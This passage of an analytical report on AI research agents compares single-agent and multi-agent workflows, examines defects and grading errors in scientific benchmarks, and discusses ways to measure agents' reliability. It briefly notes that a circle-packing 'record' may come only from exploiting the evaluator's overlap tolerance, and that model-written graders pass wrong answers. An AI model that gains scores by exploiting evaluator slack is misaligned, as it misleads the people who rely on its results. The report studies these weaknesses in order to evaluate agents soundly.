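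Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their 260 configurations and found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45 per cent. Their results fit this rule only loosely. Teams gained almost nothing on terminal tasks, where the single agent scored well below the threshold, and the best team still did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where it scored above the threshold. The model explains 37 per cent of the variation in performance among configurations left out of the fitting. It correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87 per cent of those configurations, but they come from the same six benchmarks, so its predictions could be less accurate for new kinds of task.

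Teams used 58 to 515 per cent more tokens than the single agent, so a team that only matched its performance cost more for the same result. The software and terminal results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, and none of the benchmarks is scientific.

In the drug study, screening a library of compounds in batches resembles the finance tasks, because the batches don't depend on one another. Docking a compound, simulating it and docking it again based on the result is closer to the planning tasks. Kim and colleagues tested teams with fixed structures, whereas Mimosa can in principle drop a structure that doesn't suit the task. DeepSeek did worse in the one-shot team and recovered after revision, which would fit this explanation if both changes are real.

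### One agent in every role

A search might find a good procedure that doesn't need several agents. When all the agents use one model, as they do in Mimosa, a workflow is a series of calls to that model with different instructions. A single agent can make the same calls in one conversation by taking each role in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that the single agent and the workflow produce each outcome with the same probability, provided the agent sees the same history at each step and the tools behave predictably.

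Real teams usually show each agent only part of the history, so the experiments matter more than the proof. The experiments used workflows that AFlow had designed for coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning, with GPT-4o-mini as the main executor and three trials of each condition. One agent playing all the roles performed about as well as the separate agents and cost less. In a pilot test, the single-model approach also matched one workflow that combined GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of these tasks are short, though, and a single long record should cause the most trouble in a scientific run of several hundred steps.

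The lower cost comes from caching, in which the provider stores the model's computation for text it has already read. The estimate in an earlier chapter, that four agents read about a quarter as many words as one, counts every reread word in full. With caching, a single agent that adds *c* words at each of *n* steps processes only about *cn* words in full, instead of *cn*²/2. Rereading the rest costs much less, so most of the team's saving on reading disappears.

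OneFlow, the search method in the same paper, takes advantage of this by looking for workflows with fewer agents and longer instructions. It scores each one as

*αP* − *βC*,

where *P* is performance, *C* is running cost, and *α* and *β* set their relative importance. Mimosa's judge gives no credit for a cheap workflow, so nothing discourages the search from adding an agent that barely helps. Having one DeepSeek agent carry out Mimosa's 102 final workflows would show whether their value lies in the instructions or in the separate agents.

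### The best case for evolved teams

*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few wins for a multi-agent team on a matched budget. With the same number of turns, its system, InFlowOp, beat a single agent by 7.15 to 11.97 per cent, depending on the model. InFlowOp first cuts a task into very small pieces, then merges them wherever a larger piece would lower a combined estimate of the risk of failure, the running time and the overhead of creating new agents.

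InFlowOp also repairs a workflow while it runs. Every step has a list of what it needs and what it should deliver, and a model scores how well the inputs and outputs match this list. If the inputs fall short, the system divides the step differently. If only the outputs fall short, it gives the step to another agent. The system keeps a repair only if it resolves the unmet conditions. Mimosa reruns the entire workflow after each mutation. In a workflow with five equally expensive steps, repairing one step would cost about a fifth as much as rerunning all five.

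The test used BRAID, a benchmark that Guo and colleagues built from tasks that a single agent can't solve effectively. Such tasks are a reasonable test of a team, but a laboratory can't learn from the result how much of its own work is like them. Two systems given the same number of turns can also cost different amounts, since some turns involve far more text than others.

*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports much larger gains. It used AFlow's search to produce 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of puzzle, at a total cost of about $4,454. On a navigation puzzle, teams of small models averaged 89.1 per cent, while the stronger GPT-5.4 scored 10.0 per cent on its own. On magic squares, the figures were 35.9 and 3.3 per cent. But GPT-5.4 had to answer in one go, whereas a workflow can test a partial solution and correct it. These puzzles were also among those that suited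 workflows best, because they require repeated checking of constraints. Kim and colleagues found that teams did worse than a single agent on similar tasks when that agent could also act, see the result and try again, so the checking may have mattered more than the number of agents.

AEvo, in which a second agent edits the rules of the search, makes perhaps the strongest case for evolved workflows. With Gemini-3-Flash as the executor, AEvo scored 53.8 on terminal tasks and 47.0 on abstract puzzles, while a single agent with one attempt scored 28.6 and 21.8. Zhang, Gu and colleagues did not give the single agent extra attempts to match the search's budget. In one puzzle run, an early revision by AEvo was to sample several answers and score them before choosing, which is very close to the control missing from Mimosa's test. A search can evidently discover that repeated attempts help, but a designer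 could have added them by hand.

The test on speeding up a program for a simulated processor has a better baseline, because ordinary coding agents could also revise their work for up to 100 rounds. Claude Code got the program down to 1,615 processor cycles and Codex to 1,667. Fixed evolutionary procedures did worse, reaching 2,411 at best. AEvo reached 1,138 by supervising a coding agent of the same kind.

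AEvo cost $1.23 per round on this task, against $0.96 for Codex with the same model, GPT-5.4. The total costs probably differed more, because Codex found its best program in round 4 and a run ended after 25 rounds without improvement, while AEvo was still improving in round 99. Zhang, Gu and colleagues observe that coding agents tend to stop once progress becomes difficult, and that an outer system can keep them working. AEvo's advantage was much smaller on other tasks. It tied with Codex at 2.6359 on the circle-packing problem from the first chapter, and scored 0.9459 against Claude Code's 0.9438 on a problem about mathematical functions.

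### Improving the environment instead of the workflow

Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) argue in *EurekAgent* that designers should stop prescribing how an agent does research and focus on its environment, meaning the tools, records, limits and scoring around it. As evidence, they cite ResearchClawBench, a set of 40 research tasks in ten fields, on which plain Claude Code and Codex outperformed every specialised research system tested.

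EurekAgent starts with one session that checks the software and the scoring service. It then repeats a simple cycle in which one agent proposes several ideas and up to three others develop them in parallel. Each agent chooses its own methods. The environment hides the evaluator, keeps a ranked history of solutions, shows agents the time left, and lets a person step in. Agents in the same round can't see each other's solutions, so they don't all settle on one idea too early. This addresses the lack of variety that weakens Mimosa's search, without evolving the workflow.

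With Claude Code running the open model GLM-5.1, EurekAgent slightly improved the best published AI results on three mathematical problems, at an average cost below $17. Its circle packing scored 2.635999, up from the previous best of 2.635986. The evaluator allows overlaps of up to 10⁻⁶, so every radius can grow by half that amount without any change to the arrangement. Over 26 circles this adds 0.000013, which equals the improvement. The earlier result used the same tolerance, so the comparison is fair, but the record may not reflect a better arrangement of the circles.

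EurekAgent's result on a GPU program is more substantial. Its version ran in 2,005 microseconds, 4.3 per cent faster than the best human entry that Xin and colleagues retested on the same hardware. They also ran EurekAgent once on each of seven machine-learning competitions, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. It won medals in six, while the best earlier systems won medals in five.

Xin and colleagues did not remove parts of the environment to see which mattered, nor did they run plain Claude Code with the same model and budget. Their results show that a system can do well on problems with a clear numerical score without evolving its workflow. But the system still followed a workflow, a loose cycle of proposing and implementing that people wrote in advance, so the results don't show that the workflow is irrelevant.

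### When a search seems worth its price

For the drug study, it would be sensible to start with one capable agent that has the docking and simulation software already installed. A few runs would show how often it fails and why. If the model lacks the necessary chemistry knowledge, reorganizing the workflow probably won't help. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, automatically designed agents scored between 28.5 and 31.3 on graduate-level science questions, against 30.0 for the best hand-made design. On multilingual mathematics problems, where a better procedure can help more, the score rose from 38.4 to as much as 53.5.

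If the agent instead skips a check or does things in the wrong order, a workflow search could correct this. Separate agents make most sense for work that can run in parallel, such as docking compounds against ten snapshots of the protein. The search also needs an evaluator that can identify better results. AEvo's large gains came on tasks that a program could score, and a judge that only rates plausibility gives much weaker guidance.

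The cost of designing a team of agents is easier to justify when the team is reused. *MetaAgent* (2025) designs one team for a whole type of task and found this cheaper than designing a new team for each case, but it compared costs on only eleven tasks.

If a search adds Δ*c* to the cost of a single task and Δ*p* to the chance of success, it pays off when a correct answer is worth more than Δ*c*/Δ*p*. For the move from the single DeepSeek agent to an evolved workflow, that threshold is $1.65/0.049, or about $34. This is less than the cost of an hour of most scientists' time, so the expense alone is not much of an objection. But the calculation assumes that the five-task gain is real and that repeated attempts or a stronger model wouldn't achieve more for the same money. It also assumes that a wrong answer does no harm, and the evolved workflows still failed 58 of the 102 tasks.

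## How often do scientific benchmarks give the wrong verdict?

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed defects in 12 of ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks. Repairing them changed the scores of three capable agents by only one to three tasks, according to *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026). A defective task can still give the right verdict, so we can't infer the number of wrong verdicts from the number of defective tasks. Even a few wrong verdicts matter when two systems' scores are as close as those of Mimosa and the single agent in the previous chapter, which differed by five tasks.

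### How the two benchmarks grade an agent

In ScienceAgentBench, an agent receives an instruction and some data files, and must write a Python program that analyses the data and saves the result in a given place. The benchmark has 28 tasks in psychology and cognitive science, 27 each in bioinformatics and geographic information science, and 20 in computational chemistry, according to *Poseidon* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that student annotators collected the tasks and nine subject experts checked them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes the experts as senior doctoral students and professors.

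The valid execution rate is the share of programs that run without errors and save their output in the right place. It can be far higher than the success rate, which also requires the output to pass the task's check. When Moussa and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, 89.2 per cent of its programs ran properly and 43.1 per cent succeeded. Code similarity, which compares the program's text with the reference solution, is the weakest of the measures because a program can match the reference almost line by line and still contain a mistake that ruins the result.

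Later papers differ on how the benchmark's outputs are judged. Tu and colleagues describe a deterministic script for every task, while an overview table in *Poseidon* labels the whole benchmark as judged by a language model. According to the more precise account in *Poseidon*'s appendix, fixed rules alone decide 38 tasks, while the other 64 also require a model to compare the agent's figure with a reference image and score it at least 60. Chen and colleagues also had the student annotators grade programs by hand, using rubrics. So although Mimosa's success rate doesn't depend on its own judge, most of the benchmark's tasks involve another model's judgment.

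BixBench has 205 bioinformatics questions, each with a dataset that the agent must explore to answer. It grades answers with a mix of model judges, exact text matching and checks that a number falls within a range.

Scores on ScienceAgentBench and BixBench have risen quickly. In 2025, the best ScienceAgentBench result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was 33.3 per cent, by OpenAI's o3. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 64.7 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max. The same model had the highest score on the multiple-choice version of BixBench, with 77.6 per cent. When agents had to give their own answers, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 50.2 per cent. Each model worked as a single agent at a command line. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the best achievable scores may already be higher.

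The two versions of BixBench give very different impressions of the same model. Qwen3.8-Max scored only 45.9 per cent without the answer options. Suppose there were four options per question, and it guessed at random whenever it didn't know. Its score would rise to

45.9 + 54.1/4 ≈ 59.4 per cent,

which is still 18 points short of 77.6. The options may reveal which of several defensible methods the question's author used, or the grader of open answers may reject some that are right. The multiple-choice score is probably too generous, and the open score may be too strict.

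### Four parts that have to agree

Each task consists of an instruction, a reference solution, a grading script and a software environment. A correct agent can fail if any of these contradicts another. Suppose each part has a 3 per cent chance of introducing a contradiction. The chance that a task has at least one is then

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5 per cent,

or about 12 tasks in 102. The 3 per cent is invented, but it shows how a careful team could end up with roughly the number of defects that ScienceAgentBench had.

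One confirmed defect is in a task on physiological recordings, where the instruction was to analyse "ecg_1000hz.csv" but the reference solution read "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv". Tu and colleagues propose changing the instruction to name the file that came with the task, which suggests that an agent following the original wording would have looked for a file it didn't have.

Another task asked for a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, a text notation for molecular structure, but the grading script checked for drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that followed the instruction would fail, while one that wrote names instead could pass. Moussa and colleagues fixed the task by changing the instruction to ask for names.

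Seven of the 12 defects were in instructions, four in reference solutions and one, the drug list, in a grading script. Some are minor, such as a singular name where the script required a plural, but others change the science. One task confused Pearson's *r*, which measures how closely two quantities move together, with *R*². In a simple linear fit, an *r* of 0.8 corresponds to an *R*² of 0.64, so a correct calculation of one gives the wrong value for the other.

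Human reviewers missed all of this in several rounds of review. Tu and colleagues attribute this to "solution fixation", the tendency of people who already have a solution to treat its choices as obvious. Someone who has written a task, for example, knows which file to open, so they don't notice when the instruction names the wrong one.

### Auditing a benchmark with language models

Tu and colleagues' BenchGuard puts all four parts of a task into one prompt and has a language model look for contradictions. The model first checks the reference solution against the instruction, then checks the grading script, whether the instruction is complete, and the environment. It merges reported problems that a single fix would resolve, and rates each one for severity and confidence. BenchGuard also runs simple programmed checks.

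On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 alone exactly identified 10 of the 12 confirmed defects, and five models together identified 11. With agents' attempted solutions as extra evidence, the five found all 12. These defects were themselves discovered through auditing before the benchmark's creators confirmed them, so the results aren't an independent measure of accuracy. Tu and colleagues say that more defects may exist.

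BixBench allowed a better test because experts had separately reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues, 21 of them about information missing from the question. For example, one question did not mention that the reference solution adjusted for sex when comparing gene activity between patients and controls. Between them, the five models exactly matched 20 of the 24 issues, while the best single model matched 13. The whole audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

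That coverage comes with many false or trivial alarms. The five models reported 383 possible problems in the 50 tasks, and 272 of them matched nothing on the experts' list. People still have to sort these reports, although Tu and colleagues did so in under an hour. Tu and colleagues also warn that BenchGuard's confidence ratings aren't calibrated probabilities, and recommend human approval before anyone changes a task.

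Sorting the 272 unmatched complaints turned up five tasks that seem to contain serious contradictions the experts had missed. In one, the reference solution silently drops two samples. In another, the range of acceptable numbers is inverted, so no answer can pass if the script really requires a number above the higher limit and below the lower one. All five cases are still unconfirmed. The experts also overcorrected at least once by adding a formatting rule to a question whose grader already accepted either format.

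A much wider audit flagged more tasks, but on weaker evidence. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major problem in 25.7 per cent of them, and in the same share of the 3,233 science tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested their method with Opus 4.6 on BenchGuard's 12 confirmed ScienceAgentBench defects, it found 10. But only 11 of the 27 problems it reported matched a confirmed defect exactly, and three more matched one partly. Some of the rest may be real but unconfirmed, so the true rate for science benchmarks could be well below 25.7 per cent or close to it.

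### What the repairs did to the scores

The ScienceAgentBench team released a corrected version with *D3-Gym* in April 2026. They had checked the problems BenchGuard reported themselves, then rewrote the instructions for nine tasks and updated the reference programs or results for three others. Moussa and colleagues compared three systems on the old and new versions in the same software environment.

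| System | Original success rate | Corrected success rate | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, debugging its own code | 35.3% | 38.2% | +3 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 45.1% | +1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 43.1% | 45.1% | +2 |

Adding the repaired reference programs and results usually changed the scores by at most about one more task. Claude Code led Codex by one task on the original benchmark, but the two were tied after the correction.

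Some of this change is due to chance rather than the repairs, because an agent has to run again when its instruction changes. Codex's valid execution rate fell from 89.2 to 87.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks, although clearer instructions shouldn't make programs crash. The changes in success rate probably include a similar amount of random variation.

Tu and colleagues say that corrected scores moved in both directions, which would mean that the old benchmark had also passed some wrong answers. They offer little evidence for this, listing four rises and one fall, and the fall is in valid execution rather than success. The full results in *D3-Gym* include a fall in success for a small Qwen model trained on a larger model's solutions, but its best-of-three score dropped only from 14.7 to 13.7 per cent, a difference of one task.

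Some of the rises look doubtful too. The untrained Qwen3-32B's best-of-three score went from 19.6 to 20.0 per cent. The first figure is 20 tasks out of 102, but no whole number of tasks out of 102 gives 20.0 per cent. Since 20 out of 100 does, Moussa and colleagues may have scored the model on two fewer tasks the second time, in which case it solved 20 tasks both times.

### A five-task lead on a flawed test

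When two systems take the same test, a bad grading script that fails both doesn't change the gap between their scores. A defect affects the comparison only when it causes one system to pass and the other to fail.

Suppose this happens on a quarter of the 12 defective tasks and is equally likely to favour either system. Three tasks would then be decided for the wrong reason, and their effect on the gap between Mimosa and the single agent would have a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.7 tasks. The standard error of that gap from ordinary chance is about seven tasks, as estimated in the previous chapter. The confirmed defects would therefore add less uncertainty than the lack of repeated runs.

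But repeated runs wouldn't remove the effect of a defect that consistently favours one system. If a required file is missing, a team with ten rounds of revision has more opportunities to discover this and try another file in the same folder, while a single agent with one attempt may give up. Recovering from a missing file has little to do with whether the evolved workflow does better science, though some would call it a useful skill because real data folders are often mislabelled.

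Both problems are easy to investigate with existing results. Legrand and colleagues could recount the scores on just the 90 tasks without a confirmed defect. If the five-task lead came mostly from the 12 tasks with confirmed defects, it would be weak evidence about the workflow.

Removing tasks that appear defective can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, average performance rose by 9.9 per cent. They treat the rise as a sign that defects had distorted the scores. But part of the rise may have come from removing tasks that were difficult rather than defective, since complicated instructions can look ambiguous to an auditor.

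### Wrong passes

A wrong answer that passes is probably easier to overlook than a correct answer that fails, because agents and their developers have more reason to complain about a failure than to investigate a pass. A wrong pass can also lead a self-evolving system to store a bad method in its memory, as in the earlier toxicity example.

*D3-Gym* is a rare paper that directly measures how often automated grading matches human-written grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the grading scripts for its 565 training tasks, first planning how to judge an answer and then writing the code. To test this method, doctoral students spent 175 hours writing scripts by hand for 50 separate tasks. Moussa and colleagues then graded 424 solutions with both kinds of script, which agreed 87.5 per cent of the time.

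That sounds better than it is. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Passed the hand-written script | Failed the hand-written script |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the model-written script | 39 | 33 |
| Failed the model-written script | 20 | 332 |

The model-written scripts rejected a third of the correct solutions. They also accepted 33 wrong ones, which were 9 per cent of the wrong solutions but 46 per cent of all those accepted. Because most solutions were wrong, a script that rejected every solution would have agreed with the students 86.1 per cent of the time. Moussa and colleagues describe acceptance by the model-written scripts as reliable, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

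The students' scripts aren't perfect either. For a task on predicting how readily polymers crystallise, the hand-written script required only that the average squared error stay below 350. Moussa and colleagues point out that a useless model that predicts nearly the same value for every polymer could have an error of about 300 and pass. The model-written script would have rejected such a model, because it also required the predictions to explain some of the variation between polymers. In a count like the one above, this disagreement would appear as a mistake by the model-written script.

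A suspected defect in BixBench's grader could also cause it to pass wrong answers. The grader removes the minus sign before comparing answers, so an agent that reported a decrease as an increase might get full credit.

Passing also depends on where someone set the threshold. One *D3-Gym* task asks for a temperature map of Germany from the readings of 73 weather stations. A map passes if its typical error is below 1.5 degrees. Codex's first attempt had an error of 0.78 degrees, and 40 rounds of revision reduced it to 0.12, but the benchmark would record both as successes. The error is also measured against the reference solution's map, not against measured temperatures, so a better method that disagreed with the reference would score worse.

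### Leaked answers and ceilings

A model can pass a task because it has seen the solution before. ScienceAgentBench's tasks come from public code repositories, which may well be in a model's training data. Moussa and colleagues kept those repositories out of their set of training tasks, *D3-Gym*, and Zhang and colleagues removed matches and near-duplicates from a much larger set of 97,659 training tasks. These precautions cover only the additional training, because neither team could remove what the original models had already learned. Zhang and colleagues also cut off internet access during the tests so that agents couldn't look up the papers.

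Contamination distorts comparisons between models more than comparisons between workflows. If DeepSeek has memorized a solution, both the single agent and the evolved team can use it, so both scores rise by a point and the gap between them stays the same. But if both recall 20 of the 102 answers, only 82 tasks are left to show a difference. A tester could check for memorized answers by altering the data so that the published answer is no longer correct.

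When nearly every model passes nearly every task, a benchmark is saturated and no longer separates good systems from mediocre ones. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models scored between 92.7 and 97.7 per cent on human-written materials-science questions, with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 only four points behind Claude Opus 5. On newly generated tasks in the same field, Haiku 4.5 scored 21.3 per cent and Opus 5 scored 90.0.

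ScienceAgentBench hasn't reached that stage, but its defects keep the highest score that correct programs can earn below 100 per cent. If all 12 confirmed defects caused correct programs to fail, a flawless agent would pass 90 tasks on the original version, or 88 per cent, and could score higher only by reproducing the benchmark's mistakes.

One response is to write harder tests. *BixBench3* (2026) gives an agent the raw data from a published biology study, a research objective and guidance on methods, and asks it to carry out the whole computational analysis. It covers 20 studies and grades 138 outputs. This is much closer to research than a single question, but the 138 outputs are less informative than 138 separate tasks, because an early mistake in a study can spoil several of them. With *m* outputs per study and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the effective number of independent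 outputs is roughly

138 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Each study has about seven outputs. If *ρ* were 0.5, the benchmark would be only as precise as one with about 35 independent tasks. A five-point lead would then be even harder to distinguish from luck than it is on ScienceAgentBench.

### Tests that models write for one another

Writing new tests by hand takes experts a long time, so Kim and colleagues automated the work. AutoSciBench starts from existing benchmarks and published methods, and builds each task in stages:

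1. An agent chooses a field, a type of data and the analysis to be tested.
2. It plans a question and data files so that the answer can't come from the question alone, then creates them and computes the answer.
3. Solver agents attempt the task several times. A judge rates whether the answer is checkable and how often the solvers get it right.
4. If the task is too easy or too vague, the agent revises it and tries again, for up to ten rounds. It saves lessons from the process for later tasks.

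One task concerned the short DNA tags that biologists attach to molecules to count them. In the original version, counting the distinct tags gave the right answer. The revised data included copying errors, which make one tag look like several. In all three attempts, the solver counted the faulty copies as new molecules and got the answer wrong. Real sequencing data contain such errors, so the revision made the task more realistic as well as harder.

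The generated tests were harder overall, but how much harder depended on which model wrote them. In computational biology, the ten models averaged 79.8 per cent on the human-made benchmark, 57.4 per cent on tasks written by Claude Opus 4.8 and 74.1 per cent on tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline drop of 22.4 points applies only to the tasks Opus wrote.

The added difficulty may not last long. Claude Opus 5 scored 72.7 per cent on Opus 4.8's biology tasks, compared with 50.7 per cent for Opus 4.8 itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, so that test is almost saturated.

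In AutoSciBench, the model that writes the tasks also serves as the solver used to make them harder, so the process selects for that model's particular weaknesses. On the human-made biology benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 90.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76.0. On the tasks Opus 4.8 wrote, Sonnet 5 scored higher, 59.3 to 50.7. The comparison is rough because the human-made scores come from a public leaderboard with varying settings, but one would expect a reversal if a model fills a test with questions it gets wrong. If the task-writing model and the judge share a weakness, the effect could be the opposite, since neither would identify the mistake as something to test.

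Selecting hard tasks can also select wrong answer keys. Suppose 5 per cent of draft tasks have a wrong key, and 20 per cent of the sound ones are hard. A solver that works correctly fails every task with a wrong key, so all of these look hard. Among the tasks that the system keeps for their difficulty, the share with a wrong key is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21 per cent.

The judge should remove some of these when it rates whether an answer can be checked, but it may well make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer key.

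Kim and colleagues report that the generated tasks received higher average quality ratings than the human-made ones. The ratings came from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also wrote the generated tasks. Even so, they rated the human-made materials questions as easier to check, at 4.76 out of 5, against 3.49 and 3.93 for the generated ones. The generated tasks had higher averages overall because the models rated them as more useful and better suited to agents.

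Human reviewers could check a benchmark more independently by reading only some of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues had three researchers examine each of 600 tasks sampled from their automatically generated collection, and 573 met every criterion. If a benchmark's tasks were selected for difficulty, reviewers would do best to start with those that every solver fails, because they are the most likely to have wrong answer keys.

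## What would a benchmark have to measure to show reliability?

To show reliability, a benchmark would have to measure whether a system succeeds every time it gets the same task, still succeeds after small changes to the task, and reports when it can't succeed. A benchmark that runs every task once measures capability, meaning how much of the work a system can do on average. Mimosa's 43.1 per cent comes from one run per task, so it provides very little evidence of reliability. The benchmarks that measure reliability mostly cover customer service, general web research and industrial statistics. On those tasks, agents are less reliable than their success rates suggest.

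### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its best-of-*k* success is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works,

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

and its all-of-*k* success is the chance that every attempt works,

*p*ᵏ.

Papers often write the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. A benchmark works out each figure for every task and then averages over the tasks, so two systems with the same overall success rate can get very different results if their successes are spread differently across tasks.

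Two systems could each average 70 per cent on 100 tasks. One is unsteady and solves each task with probability 0.7. The other is steady and always solves the same 70 tasks but never the other 30.

| | One attempt | Best-of-three | All-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady system | 70% | 97% | 34% |
| Steady system | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A success rate of 70 per cent is compatible with any all-of-three figure between these extremes. Which system is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the answers. If a laboratory can check them quickly and accurately, it would prefer the unsteady system, because three attempts would give it a correct answer on about 97 tasks. If it can't, as in much of the drug study, it would prefer the steady system, because users can at least learn which kinds of task to give it.

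Estimating all-of-*k* success takes more than *k* runs. If a system solves a task in four of five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimated chance that three runs all succeed is 40 per cent. Cubing the observed rate of 0.8 would wrongly give 51 per cent. A short perfect record proves little, because a system that solves a task only 55 per cent of the time will still get five out of five about one time in twenty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate is above 95 per cent, a system needs 59 successes in a row.

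### Repeats, rewordings and faults

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two non-scientific benchmarks, five times per task. GAIA has 165 general questions that require web browsing and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, and the team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

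They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as

(2*p̂* − 1)²,

where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The formula in an earlier version of the paper gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, an error that Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains and corrects. Five runs also flatter an erratic agent a little, since one that succeeded purely by coin toss would average 0.2.

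An agent can score well on outcome consistency by failing the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7 per cent of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.83 of an agent that solves 74.6 per cent. Consistency therefore means little without the success rate. All-of-*k* success combines the two.

Outcomes varied between runs even with random sampling turned off wherever a model allowed it. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task.

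To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided each agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal success rate, capping the result at 1. They made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed formats (such as "14:00" to "2:00 PM"), and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most agents handled the faults and new formats well. Rewording lowered success rates more, with scores between 0.76 and 0.96. At 0.76, an agent that normally solves half its tasks would solve 38 per cent of them.

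An evolved workflow could be more fragile than these agents, because the search tunes its instructions to one wording and one set of files. In the earlier gene-activity example, the search added a validation agent that rereads a mislabelled file with tabs as the separator. A robustness test would run the finished workflow on a file that really uses commas, or on one with a renamed column, and check whether the analysis still works.

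### Knowing when not to answer

An agent's stated confidence can be right on average without showing which answers are likely to be wrong. A system that gets 70 of 100 tasks right and reports 70 per cent confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the 30 failures from the successes. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average.

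The difference matters when a wrong answer does harm. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost *c*, and an abstention count as 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds

*c*/(1 + *c*).

If following up a false lead does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80 per cent. Both systems would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per task if they answered everything. The steady system would average +0.7 if it could recognise the 30 tasks it fails and abstain from them. The unsteady system cannot do this because its chance of being right is 70 per cent on every task, so it should abstain from all of them unless someone can check its answers.

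Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On Princeton University's tracker, the best discrimination score among the 15 agents is 0.75, and the agent with the highest success rate, 80.0 per cent, scores only 0.54. Defective tasks also distort these measurements, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

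Across two years of models, success rates rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. These results come from two benchmarks, each tested with one agent design, so other designs might do better.

### Rerunning the workflow and rerunning the search

An evolving system's results depend on chance in two ways. The search may find a good workflow or a poor one, and the workflow it finds may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Rerunning the final workflow measures only the second kind of variation.

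Suppose half of all searches on a task end with a workflow that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the other half with one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The average is 70 per cent. A team that searches once and reruns the result 20 times will probably observe a rate near 90 or near 50, and nothing in its data will reveal that another search might have ended differently. With *S* searches and *R* runs of each final workflow, the variance of the measured average is

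*σ*ₛ²/*S* + *σ*ᵣ²/(*SR*),

where *σ*ₛ² is the variance between searches and *σ*ᵣ² the average variance between runs of one workflow. More reruns shrink only the second term. In this example, one search with 20 runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Five searches with four runs each have the same total of 20 runs and a standard error of 13 points.

The chance of succeeding in all three attempts also depends on whether the team repeats the workflow or the whole search. If half of searches produce a workflow that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and half produce one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time, running each search's final workflow three times gives an average chance of three successes of (0.9³ + 0.5³)/2, or 43 per cent. Starting a new search for every attempt gives 0.7³, or 34 per cent. Which figure is relevant depends on how the system is used. AFlow's users search once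 and reuse the workflow, so they need to know how reliable that workflow is and how much results vary between searches. Mimosa runs a new search for each task, so for its users each attempt includes the search.

Repeating Mimosa's search would be affordable. The published cost for all 102 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 is $173, so five complete repetitions would cost about $865. If a system has a memory, each repetition should start from an identical copy of it, because a later search could otherwise read what an earlier one stored. The team also has to report every search, because reporting only the best of five would bring back the bias of picking the luckiest workflow.

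### Stopping when the data are no good

Sometimes the correct finding is that the data are inadequate for the analysis. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act on such a finding. Its 97 tasks come from 15 cases in industrial process analysis and follow a quality-control method with five stages: define, measure, analyse, improve and control. Each stage has prerequisites. For example, before studying why a manufactured part varies, an engineer checks the measuring instrument. The instrument must account for no more than 30 per cent of the variation in the study and distinguish at least five levels. If it fails, any analysis that relies on its readings is invalid.

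The benchmark includes 40 decision points, each in two versions that differ only in the data. In the "go" version the prerequisite holds and the agent should continue, while in the "no-go" version the prerequisite fails and the agent should stop or take another route. An agent that always continued would get every no-go decision wrong, and an overcautious agent would get the go decisions wrong.

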